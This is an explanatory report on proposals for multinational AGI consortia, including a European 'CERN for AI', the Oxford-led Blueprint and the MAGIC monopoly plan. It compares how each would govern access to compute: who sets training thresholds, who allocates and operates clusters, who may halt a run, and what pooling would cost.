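# Proposals for multinational AGI consortia and how they would govern access to compute

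## What these consortia are and what control of compute means

A multinational AGI consortium is a proposed body through which several governments would jointly own, fund or oversee the development of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Some proposals would set up a public laboratory alongside the private ones, and at least one would give a single international laboratory a legal monopoly on building the most capable systems. Another would have states own shares in a joint company, as they once did in the satellite operator Intelsat.

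*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that private companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most frontier model training. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time.) No consortium has a monopoly on this training today. The proposals would change this arrangement, and most would do so by controlling compute: the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculation those machines perform.

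### Why the most capable models need large clusters

A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice means a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers begin with weights that do nothing useful. They feed text through the network, measure how wrong its output is, nudge every weight a little to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. The whole process is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. A common rule of thumb, in which a token is a word or a piece of one, goes:

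training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

By the formula, training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. One H100 would need about 7,000 years to finish, a thousand would need seven years, and 25,000 would need about three and a half months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the chips also have to exchange results throughout the run, and that distance makes this exchange less efficient, so developers usually put them together in large data centres. A group of chips that works as one system is called a cluster.

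Developers pay for more compute because general performance improves fairly predictably as training compute grows. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the study's trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts of power. The study also found that the share of AI supercomputers owned by governments and universities has shrunk.

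The case for pooling starts from these costs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading cluster would rise from $3 billion to about $21 billion over the same years. It distinguishes the cost of running a finished model, which rises with the number of users and can be covered by each country for its own share, from the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. Ten countries that trained one model together and split the bill evenly would each pay a tenth of what it would cost to train the model alone.

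Cost explains why governments might want to share a cluster. To argue that controlling the cluster should also bring control over what gets built, Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Chips are physical objects, and a large cluster needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Its owner can shut people out, and anyone with access can measure how much calculation it has done. A handful of firms also dominate several key steps in the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A team with excellent researchers and good data therefore cannot train a frontier model without a cluster, and whoever runs the cluster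 can turn that team away.

Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government, or a group of governments, could use compute to see who is building what, steer resources toward some systems and away from others, and enforce rules against the rest. They mention a joint AI "megaproject" as one way of steering but do not recommend it. They disagree on which of their mechanisms would be desirable, if any, and list the concentration of power among the risks.

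The control is also less complete than the comparison suggests. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more people could afford it. Some narrow models with dangerous abilities already need little compute. Once a training run has finished, anyone who obtains a copy of the weights and has enough compute to run the model can use it without access to the cluster that trained it. Controlling a cluster therefore gives a consortium much more influence over which large models are created than over what happens to them afterwards.

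### Who holds the world's compute

Estimates of how the world's compute is divided depend on what is counted. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75%, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The first two figures rest on a May 2025 count of computing clusters by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A chart in the Blueprint, dated October 2025, shows about 1.08 million H100-equivalents (the performance of that many H100 chips) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. These total roughly 1.4 million, but Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million. Growth between the two counts can explain only part of this gap. The 75–15–5 split is best read as an estimate from the clusters researchers could identify.

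Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic chip production. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. There is less evidence for Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes a current share of roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

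All of these figures measure where the machines are. Ownership is even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Both location and ownership matter to a consortium, because the country where a data centre stands can send in the police, while the country where its owner is incorporated can put pressure on the company wherever its machines are.

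World compute capacity has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so a group of countries that held 5% of it and bought nothing for a year would end up with about 1.5%. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading frontier laboratories, although their share is rising. A consortium that sought a monopoly by absorbing those laboratories and their machines would therefore still leave many chips outside its control, and it would need some way of knowing what people were doing with them.

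### Five decisions inside "access to compute"

Governing access to compute involves at least five decisions, and a proposal can give each of them to a different party.

1. Who sets the threshold? Someone has to fix the size of training run, in FLOP, above which a run needs permission or becomes illegal. A threshold can also do less than that: the EU's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer takes on extra duties but does not need a permit. Since the cost of a given capability keeps falling, whoever sets the number also has to keep revising it.

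2. Who selects projects? A cluster can do only so much at once. Someone must choose between, say, a new general-purpose model, a model for drug discovery and six months of safety experiments. Project approval, the decision that a particular run or other use of the machines may go ahead, belongs here.

3. Who operates the machines? These are the people with the passwords, the building keys and the power contract. They might work for the consortium, for a company under contract, or for an agency of the host state, meaning the country on whose territory the data centre stands.

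4. Who may stop a run? Tests partway through training might show an ability that nobody wanted. The right to order a halt and the practical means of causing one can belong to different people. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, a technical arrangement in which a computer or model works only if several parties consent, as one way of joining the two.

5. Who may use the finished model? Someone decides which members receive a copy of the weights, which of them can only send questions to a model that runs elsewhere, and on what terms outsiders get anything.

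Companies already divide some forms of control over compute. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so one company may choose the project while another owns the hardware. A consortium could divide control further. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, for example, the member states ban frontier training runs outside the project and vote in proportion to their shares, while contractors do the development. Saying that the members "control" that project does not specify whose staff could switch off the machines.

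The five decisions are also unequal in practice. A committee may have the formal right to select and stop projects, but if the operators ignore it, the run continues until someone cuts the power. A member that takes a copy of the weights bypasses all the other decisions, at least for that model. Voting shares, which tend to be the most detailed part of such proposals, can therefore be a poor guide to who is in charge.

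### From the Baruch Plan to "CERN for AI"

Proposals to put a dangerous technology under one international owner are older than AI. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and licensed and inspected all others. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan was never adopted.

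CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, followed in 1954 and still operates. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, CERN's founders wanted to pool expertise and money for basic research on a scale that no single country could afford. Baruch's authority would have had the power to forbid, whereas CERN builds accelerators and has no say over those that others build. People who invoke CERN in the AI debate have sometimes wanted the powers of the Baruch Plan, though the comparison to CERN does not suggest them.

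Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). From 2018, CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, took up the phrase. Its paper *A European Vision for AI* proposed a central facility with "Google-scale" computing, where researchers would work for limited periods and there would be no permanent scientific staff. The plan was meant to keep European science competitive and included no power over anyone else's computers.

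In 2023, Ho and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, published the first careful classification of the options, which describes four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other two would do technical work. A Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership, would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and spread access to them, particularly to poorer countries. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them compute and access to advanced models to study how to make such models safe.

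Ho and colleagues cite CERN as the precedent for the safety project, while their precedents for the joint developer include global vaccine funds and the atomic authority of 1946. They assign control over inputs such as compute to the standards body, which is separate from the joint developer. Several later proposals merge those two roles. Ho and colleagues also warn that the Collaborative might be unable to share a technology with military uses widely. They add that the safety project might not get access to the companies' models and could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risky work happens.

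The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the CERN label. It reportedly found that the label had four different meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way of keeping Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

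The plans differ even within the last of these meanings. A Future of Life Institute report (2024) describes a version that would bring frontier training runs into one facility, alongside a monitoring agency backed by chip import restrictions. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies but might be spread over many sites. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European institution that builds AI people can trust. In a project for a 2023 AI governance course, Darryl Wright compared such proposals, found some of them vague, and could not tell whether they were meant to advance safety or capabilities.

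Part of the dispute is over which projects deserve comparison with CERN. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, lists six attributes that it believes made CERN succeed, and Science|Business' opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* uses them to argue that none of the Commission's own initiatives qualifies. CERN was founded by an international treaty, is funded only with public money, and has a governing council to which each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate. According to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, critics of CAIRNE's plan, including the rival research network ELLIS, reply that AI research does not need its computing power in one place, and some call the comparison "misleading" because the politics of the 1950s were so different. Neither side was arguing about the compute threshold or the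 power to stop a training run, two things a physics laboratory had never needed rules for.

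## A shared laboratory alongside private ones: CERN for AI and middle-power partnerships

Some proposals would have countries pool their computers to build a publicly controlled frontier laboratory large enough to compete with the private ones. Member countries would decide what runs on their own machines but would not impose a compute threshold on anyone else, so OpenAI and DeepSeek could carry on as before. The project would therefore need no inspectors and no agreement with the United States or China, although it would have to buy most of its chips from an American company.

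The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has developed this idea in unusual detail. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) made the case for a European laboratory and estimated its cost, but left most of its governance for later. The centre addressed governance in its institutional blueprint of early 2025, which followed five months of research and is offered as a starting point for debate.

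### What €30–35 billion would buy

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues estimated that such a body would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each holding two AI chips, to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. They put the total cost at €31.5 billion over three years.

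| Item | € billion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 13 | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | 6.5 | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | 5 | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | 1.5 | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | 1 | Maintenance and governance |

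More than three-quarters of the money would go on data centres and the equipment in them. The energy budget looks too high, since the stated price and load come to about €0.9 billion. Each of the 400,000 chips is somewhat more than twice as powerful as an H100, so the order would equal roughly 900,000 H100s, or about 5% of Stanford HAI's current figure for the world total. Europe's publicly funded "AI Factories" are far smaller. Each could spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for some 5,000 superchips.

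Juijn and colleagues would limit the project to between one and five campuses because splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down, even though every member state would like a data centre of its own. The researchers would work together in a separate talent hub. If there were five campuses, each would have 40,000 superchips, enough to train a model as large as those the leading companies had in development in 2024.

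The laboratory would aim to develop trustworthy AI, which the report treats as an unsolved scientific problem. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against competing with the American companies using the same method, since the companies have more experience, years of unpublished improvements and better machines. The companies also tend to copy one another, so if their method cannot produce trustworthy systems, they will probably all fail. The laboratory would instead run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches. One might build systems with a mathematical proof that they cannot act outside set limits. Another might use mechanistic interpretability, a family of techniques for working out what a network is computing. The laboratory could still train conventional large models to earn money and teach staff to run big clusters. Its leadership would divide the compute among the programmes.

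The 2025 blueprint divides the work into foundational research, scaling (turning promising methods into large models), applications and hardware. The Centre wants at least a quarter of both compute and staff spending to go to foundational research, because it expects resources to shift toward quick results otherwise. On a cluster of 200,000 superchips, this would reserve the equivalent of at least 50,000. Neither document contains any other numerical rule for allocating compute.

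### Who would choose the work

The Centre borrows its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. Such an agency hires strong scientists as programme directors, gives each a budget, a hard problem and a fixed term, and mostly leaves them alone. Directors award grants, set challenges and pick partners from universities and companies. The Centre's programmes would last five to seven years. A programme would qualify if it served the mission, could have a transformative result and would probably not happen elsewhere. The Centre would accept a success rate of one programme in ten.

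The laboratory's leadership would approve programmes, and each Programme Director would then choose the projects within their programme. The leadership would start with an Executive Director, responsible for the whole institution, and four other directors, responsible for research, infrastructure, security and operations. The Executive Director could appoint, dismiss and overrule the other four.

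A Member Representative Board of politicians would sit above the leadership. Each country would nominate one representative, and a supermajority, such as two-thirds, would have to approve each nominee. Each country's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. The European Commission might hold an extra seat to break ties. Changes to operations or to expansion policy could need two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on the laboratory's purpose. The Centre does not specify the voting weights and leaves the exact majority for the founders to negotiate.

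The politicians would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership and approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions", but would have no part in daily operations. The Centre argues that governments with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. It models the arrangement on the European Space Agency, where a council of states sets strategy and a director general runs the agency. It also rejects a board of scientists, reasoning that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would only push governments to influence it behind the scenes.

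Two expert boards would advise the politicians. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory on strategic matters, publish some of its findings and advise the Director of Research on which programmes to start. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to enlarge and which models to release. It would also work with the leadership to write a Safety and Security Framework, whose rules would tighten as models pass certain levels of ability, and would audit whether the leadership followed those rules.

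Companies would have only an advisory role, but they could fund particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property, and they could rent spare compute. The Centre proposes no rule for what renters may train, so a company could in principle rent a campus for a few months and build a model there that no programme panel had reviewed.

The Centre names the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as natural founding members alongside the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get cloud-based products and non-sensitive research. The members could suspend a country's votes, cut its access or expel it for a serious breach, such as passing technology to outsiders. The Centre considers these powers a safeguard that many international bodies lack.

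### One project, from idea to machine time

Suppose Canada has joined, and a computer scientist in Toronto wants to build models whose outputs provably stay within fixed limits. The Centre lists such work as an example of foundational research.

The scientist answers an open call for proposals. If the application succeeds, the scientist becomes a probationary Programme Director and has three months to refine the plan and defend it. The Director of Research appoints a panel of independent experts to help the scientist and judge the plan. By the end of that period, the plan must state a strategy, the resources it needs, measures of success and dates for review. The scientist therefore requests compute as one item in this plan. The panel makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides.

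The leadership also assigns a security tier. Juijn and colleagues take their levels from a scale by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that runs from SL1 (enough to stop amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Most research would be at SL1–2 and open to partners. Sensitive work would be at SL3–4, which should stop criminal syndicates and most routine operations by leading state hackers. A programme on automated cyberattack and defence would almost certainly be in the upper tier and work in-house at a central facility. The Toronto programme would probably be in the lower tier, so its teams could stay at their universities and use the nearest compute hub.

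After approval, the Programme Director can spend the programme's resources fairly freely. But if two programmes want the same 40,000 superchips in the same month, the leadership decides, and the Executive Director has the final say. The Centre describes no scoring system, queue or right of appeal.

Two years later the method works on small models, and the Toronto scientist wants to try it on a very large one. If this counts as a significant scaling decision, the Scaling and Deployment Board proposes it and the politicians vote. But the Centre does not define "significant", in FLOP or any other unit. Nor does the design specify who classifies the request, though that person decides whether the member states have any say in it. The leadership could plausibly treat a run ten times larger than the last one as a routine step in an approved programme.

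If the run began to show a dangerous ability, the Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would share responsibility for applying the safety framework. The Centre does not explicitly give either of them the right to halt the run. The leadership could presumably halt it, since it controls the machines day to day. The politicians could replace an Executive Director who refused to do so, though probably not before the run had finished.

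The laboratory would publish the weights of most finished models, license riskier ones to vetted firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines, where customers could query but not copy them.

The leadership makes the important decisions at nearly every step. This is by design, because the authors fear bureaucracy more than a strong director. They expect that balance to change as AI improves, and propose a Responsible Governance Plan that would set out in advance which developments should trigger new checks. The Mission Alignment Board would write the plan after the laboratory opened, so a government that joined at the start would be promising billions of euros before it knew what those checks were.

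### The treaty version

CAIRNE, the research confederation whose six criteria for a "CERN for AI" appeared earlier, wants a different kind of institution. Its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, call on EU countries and like-minded partners to copy CERN's treaty, public funding and pairing of scientific and political delegates, and to put the laboratory in one place. Scientists would work there for a period and then take what they learned back to their home institutions.

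The Centre rejected a treaty as too slow. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that the Centre commissioned to write a legal analysis, favours a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body that the EU can create under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened ten months after the Commission proposed it. But in their report on 2023, the EU's auditors found that it had only 36 staff and had difficulty recruiting specialists. The Centre blames rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and believes a new body could avoid them.

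The legal form of a shared laboratory affects who controls its computers. In the Centre's design, scientists advise a board of politicians, and companies can fund the programmes they like. Hoos and Irgens would give scientists seats on the governing body and exclude private funding, so no company could pay to have its preferred work done first and governments would have to pay for all the chips. The treaty would also make the laboratory independent of the Commission, which would hold the tie-breaking vote in one variant of the Centre's plan.

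A treaty also offers durability. The Centre estimates that AI chips last about four years on average, so a laboratory that spent €25 billion on data centres would need to replace most of the hardware before the end of the decade. Members of the original CERN commit for at least seven years. A Joint Undertaking could start sooner, but it would have to secure much of its funding again in each EU budget. Neither side has shown that its proposed structure could both start quickly and fund a second generation of chips.

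Hoos and Irgens address the allocation of machine time only through the balance of delegates. Two delegates per country can govern an institution, but they will not meet every week to schedule a cluster. Someone would still have to do what the Centre's Executive Director does, and the CAIRNE criteria do not cover how the council would appoint or constrain that person.

### The Oxford-led Blueprint

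Hoos also put his name to a broader and looser plan, Abecassis and colleagues' *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and researchers and policy specialists from several European countries, Canada, South Korea and India. The blueprint is meant for what it calls "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent, data and computers but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. It does not list the members, and participation could range from founding member to research partner.

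Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers face a dilemma. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can read sensitive data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those models to stay independent, their economies and armed forces fall behind. Downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, solves only part of the problem, because licences can restrict military use and governments may block the release of the most capable models on security grounds. Backing national champions gives each country more control but duplicates infrastructure. They conclude that only a partnership could give its members AI that is near the frontier, under their own control and affordable.

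The Blueprint's central economic idea is pooled pre-training. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, and it produces a base model that can do many things but none of them reliably. In the second stage, post-training, developers adapt the base model to follow instructions, write code or read X-rays. The partnership would pay for the base model once, and companies in the member countries would compete on what they built from it. The Blueprint compares this with railways and public utilities, which spare each firm the cost of building its own infrastructure.

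Pooling in this form would make allocation easier because members would have to agree only on a few very large runs, not on every product. For each run, they would decide how much text to use in which languages, how big the model should be, what safety tests to apply and when to start. Allocation would also be harder because a country that lost such an argument could not run its preferred version the following month, when the cluster would be busy and the budget spent.

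Abecassis and colleagues propose a "semi-distributed structure" for compute, with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. The pool could include Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 graphics chips, and the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Some training could run across several sites at once. They cite a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, a method in which each site keeps its own data and shares only updates to the model, but concede that concentrated compute will keep a performance advantage. They say the partnership could begin by renting compute, but over time should rely as little as possible on machines that are in non-member countries or belong to foreign companies.

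The plan's largest gap is that it does not specify who would decide what runs on the shared compute. Abecassis and colleagues want "member state oversight with operational autonomy for appointed leadership", a phrase that would fit either the Centre's laboratory or CERN. They suggest a mixture of many small exploratory efforts and a few large training projects, but do not say how to divide compute between them or who would choose. Members might receive licences and access in proportion to what they contributed. If Germany put Jupiter into the pool, the Blueprint would not settle whether German researchers or the partnership's leadership had priority in using it. The Blueprint deliberately leaves these matters open so as not to pre-empt the founding members, who would also choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options.

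Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that members' rights to shared infrastructure should depend on their contributions. "Major allocations" would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate or block decisions, and professionals would make the technical decisions. Members could still run national projects and work with American or Chinese firms, as long as they did not divert shared assets to them. This is closer to an allocation rule than anything in the Blueprint, but the paper does not make clear how large a "major" allocation is, just as the Centre does not make clear what counts as a "significant" decision.

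Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has sketched a version with a much smaller role for governments. His June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, describes a private, company-like body that would copy the structure of a frontier laboratory and have as much autonomy as possible. Each country would appoint a "czar" to translate between politicians and engineers. The founders would hire the best engineers, give them enormous amounts of compute and not interfere. That may well be the quickest way to build a good model, but it would leave the countries that paid for the cluster with little say over its use.

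### The catch-up objection

Critics reply that the new laboratory would trail the frontier however its members governed it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, talent or technology) against building their own models at all costs. He argues that they would waste time and money on a low-margin part of the industry where the winner takes most of the market. He thinks they should buy access to the best models from several suppliers and keep less capable models of their own in reserve.

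The Centre would have €31.5 billion over three years, or about $12 billion a year. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, an average of more than $140 billion each. The European laboratory would therefore have less than a tenth of its average rival's annual budget, and it would start years behind. Brookings estimates that even an effort focused on industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments can supply tens of billions.

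Juijn and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their main reply is that the laboratory would pursue a portfolio of neglected methods, since a late entrant does better to try a different approach than to follow the leaders. But the laboratory would publish most of its results, so if it found a better method, companies with ten times the compute could adopt it within months, and Europe would gain little commercial lead. If the aim were safer AI everywhere, the founders would want this rapid copying. The Centre wants the institution to be both a safety laboratory and a competitor, and the reply works much better for the first aim than for the second.

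A second reply points to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to the leaders' in early 2025 on a comparatively small budget. The Centre took this as a sign that the biggest spenders would not necessarily win, and Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral to similar effect. The example is now less persuasive, because a consortium that repeated DeepSeek's achievement would produce a model similar to ones its members can already download. Brookings observes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost so little to obtain that they weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

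Abecassis and colleagues also reply that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier". They say a respectable second place would still raise productivity, strengthen members in negotiations and train people who would otherwise work abroad. Those benefits are reasonable to expect, but they also write that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce the members' exposure to dependency and weakness, the dangers that the partnership exists to address. The plan can survive being a few months behind, but if the gap grew to two years, the members would have good data centres, some useful specialists and the same dependence on foreign models as before.

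Their evidence that the talent exists is also weaker than it sounds. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that includes anyone who was born or works elsewhere. A French researcher who has spent twenty years at an American company qualifies. The count shows how many people a partnership could try to recruit, but not how many would leave their current jobs.

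Events in 2026 have strengthened the other half of the argument. When the Blueprint appeared, a sudden loss of access to American models was hypothetical. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on decisions in Washington.

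Yet the Carnegie article lists pooled frontier development as only one of several strategies. Winter-Levy and co-authors argue that the right choice depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. A shared laboratory would add little if the premium is small, because members could use open models instead. A frontier model of their own would be most valuable when the premium is large and progress is fast, but that is also when a late starter is least likely to catch up. The plan therefore makes most sense when the premium is high enough to matter and progress is slow enough for a newcomer to catch up.

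The Carnegie paper describes leverage over the supply chain as a safer bet because it helps in almost every future the paper examines. A country that makes something American AI companies cannot do without can discourage a cut-off. Leicht's plan for a joint laboratory depends on the same leverage. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* reports that he expects the United States to respond to such a project with tariffs, reduced intelligence sharing or a block on Nvidia's exports. He wants the members to threaten to withhold their own supplies in return, including the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. According to Reed, Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

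Brookings also wants countries to share major training runs, compute and testing, but it would focus the effort on factories, power grids, hospitals and ports, where buyers care who controls the system and may refuse a Chinese supplier at any price. It says the coalition should use a cheap open model where one would do the job securely, instead of building its own for symbolic reasons. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics with money from 44 companies and organisations, could serve as a first joint venture. Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export decisions, as Brookings acknowledges. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, are more hopeful about general models. They argue that middle powers can build a "world-class" set of AI technologies if they coordinate energy, compute, data and talent,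 and they cite European cooperation in the 1970s as a precedent.

As of late 2026, the case for a shared general-purpose laboratory rests mainly on the risk of losing access to other people's models. The laboratory would insure against that loss, but its cost has risen steeply since the Centre estimated it in 2024.

### What safety would gain

A shared laboratory that places no restrictions on private ones can make AI safer only by influencing what others choose to do. Abecassis and colleagues expect companies to behave more responsibly because they would be competing with the partnership for scarce researchers. The Centre hopes that its safety framework would set an example and start a "race to the top". Neither offers evidence that a company under commercial pressure would follow the example of a smaller public rival.

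The laboratory has a better chance of producing useful research. University scientists who study how models work rarely have access to large clusters, and some interpretability research seems to need a great deal of compute. Fifty thousand superchips reserved for foundational work would let them attempt experiments they can't run now. They would not need the world's best model either. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if open models stay close to the frontier, the laboratory should build on them and study them rather than duplicate the companies' work. Trailing by several months would therefore hurt the safety research much less than it would hurt the members' independence. Methods that work on weaker models may still fail on stronger ones, and the Centre itself quotes OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems.

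It is unclear how much of the foundational quarter would go to safety. The Centre's examples include more reliable reasoning, which makes a model more capable as well as more trustworthy. The other three-quarters could go to scaling, applications and hardware. The institution is supposed to strengthen Europe's economy from the first day and eventually be able to extend the abilities of the world's most advanced systems. Governments that had spent €30 billion would want visible results. The laboratory could become another competitor in a race that its own founders consider dangerous, and the advisory boards could object but not overrule the director.

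Juijn and colleagues also propose a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure), whose work would not depend on the laboratory winning the AI race. RAID would test models, receive reports of dangerous abilities from companies and outside experts, and warn the relevant national authorities. It would stay separate from regulators so that companies would have less reason to hide problems from it. Reporting would be voluntary, and unlike an international inspectorate, RAID could not demand access. If a company in California began a training run that alarmed the member governments, RAID could warn them, but the laboratory's founding documents would give them no power to stop it.

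## One laboratory with a legal monopoly: the Multinational AGI Consortium

Under the proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), only one international laboratory could legally train AI models above a certain size, a power that the European designs lack. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis present MAGIC as one possible arrangement and accept that other international bodies could exist beside it. They cite CERN's exclusive hold on its particle collider as a precedent, but MAGIC's monopoly, unlike CERN's, would depend on a worldwide ban.

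### The case for a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues think that auditing a model after its developer has finished it, as some plans for governing AI propose, is too late, because a system can gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Governments likewise try to control biological weapons before anyone engineers one. To act before a dangerous model exists, supervisors would have to watch the training run constantly and be able to abort it. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that all such training should take place in one central facility.

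That conclusion needs another premise, since supervisors with the power to abort a run could also work in each company's data centre. The paper's remarks on competition supply most of that premise. Safer designs carry a "safety tax" because they take longer to develop and perform worse, while connecting a model to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more capable and easier to sell. A company that accepts these drawbacks loses customers to one that doesn't. With no lawful rivals, MAGIC could work slowly without losing customers to a competitor, and its mandate would be to prioritise safety over speed when building models.

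Another reason to centralise is that a monopoly could keep safety research secret when spreading it would make AI more dangerous. Today's models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody understands their internal workings well. MAGIC might try to reduce the danger by getting the same abilities from a smaller black box. If it published the method, someone could apply it to the largest existing model and get a much more capable one. The European laboratory would find it harder to keep such a result secret because it would publish most of its work.

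### How the monopoly would work

Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent machines to most AI developers, to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They argue that a country would not need a new monitoring system because cloud companies already track the size of runs for business reasons. Members would check one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting data centres.

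Cloud companies can enforce a limit on their customers more easily than on themselves. Google and Meta train models on machines they own, so enforcing the ban on them would depend almost entirely on the inspectors.

The authors expect chips to become cheaper and more powerful, which would let more people break the ban, so they also propose controls on the hardware. Members would keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023. The paper quotes compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

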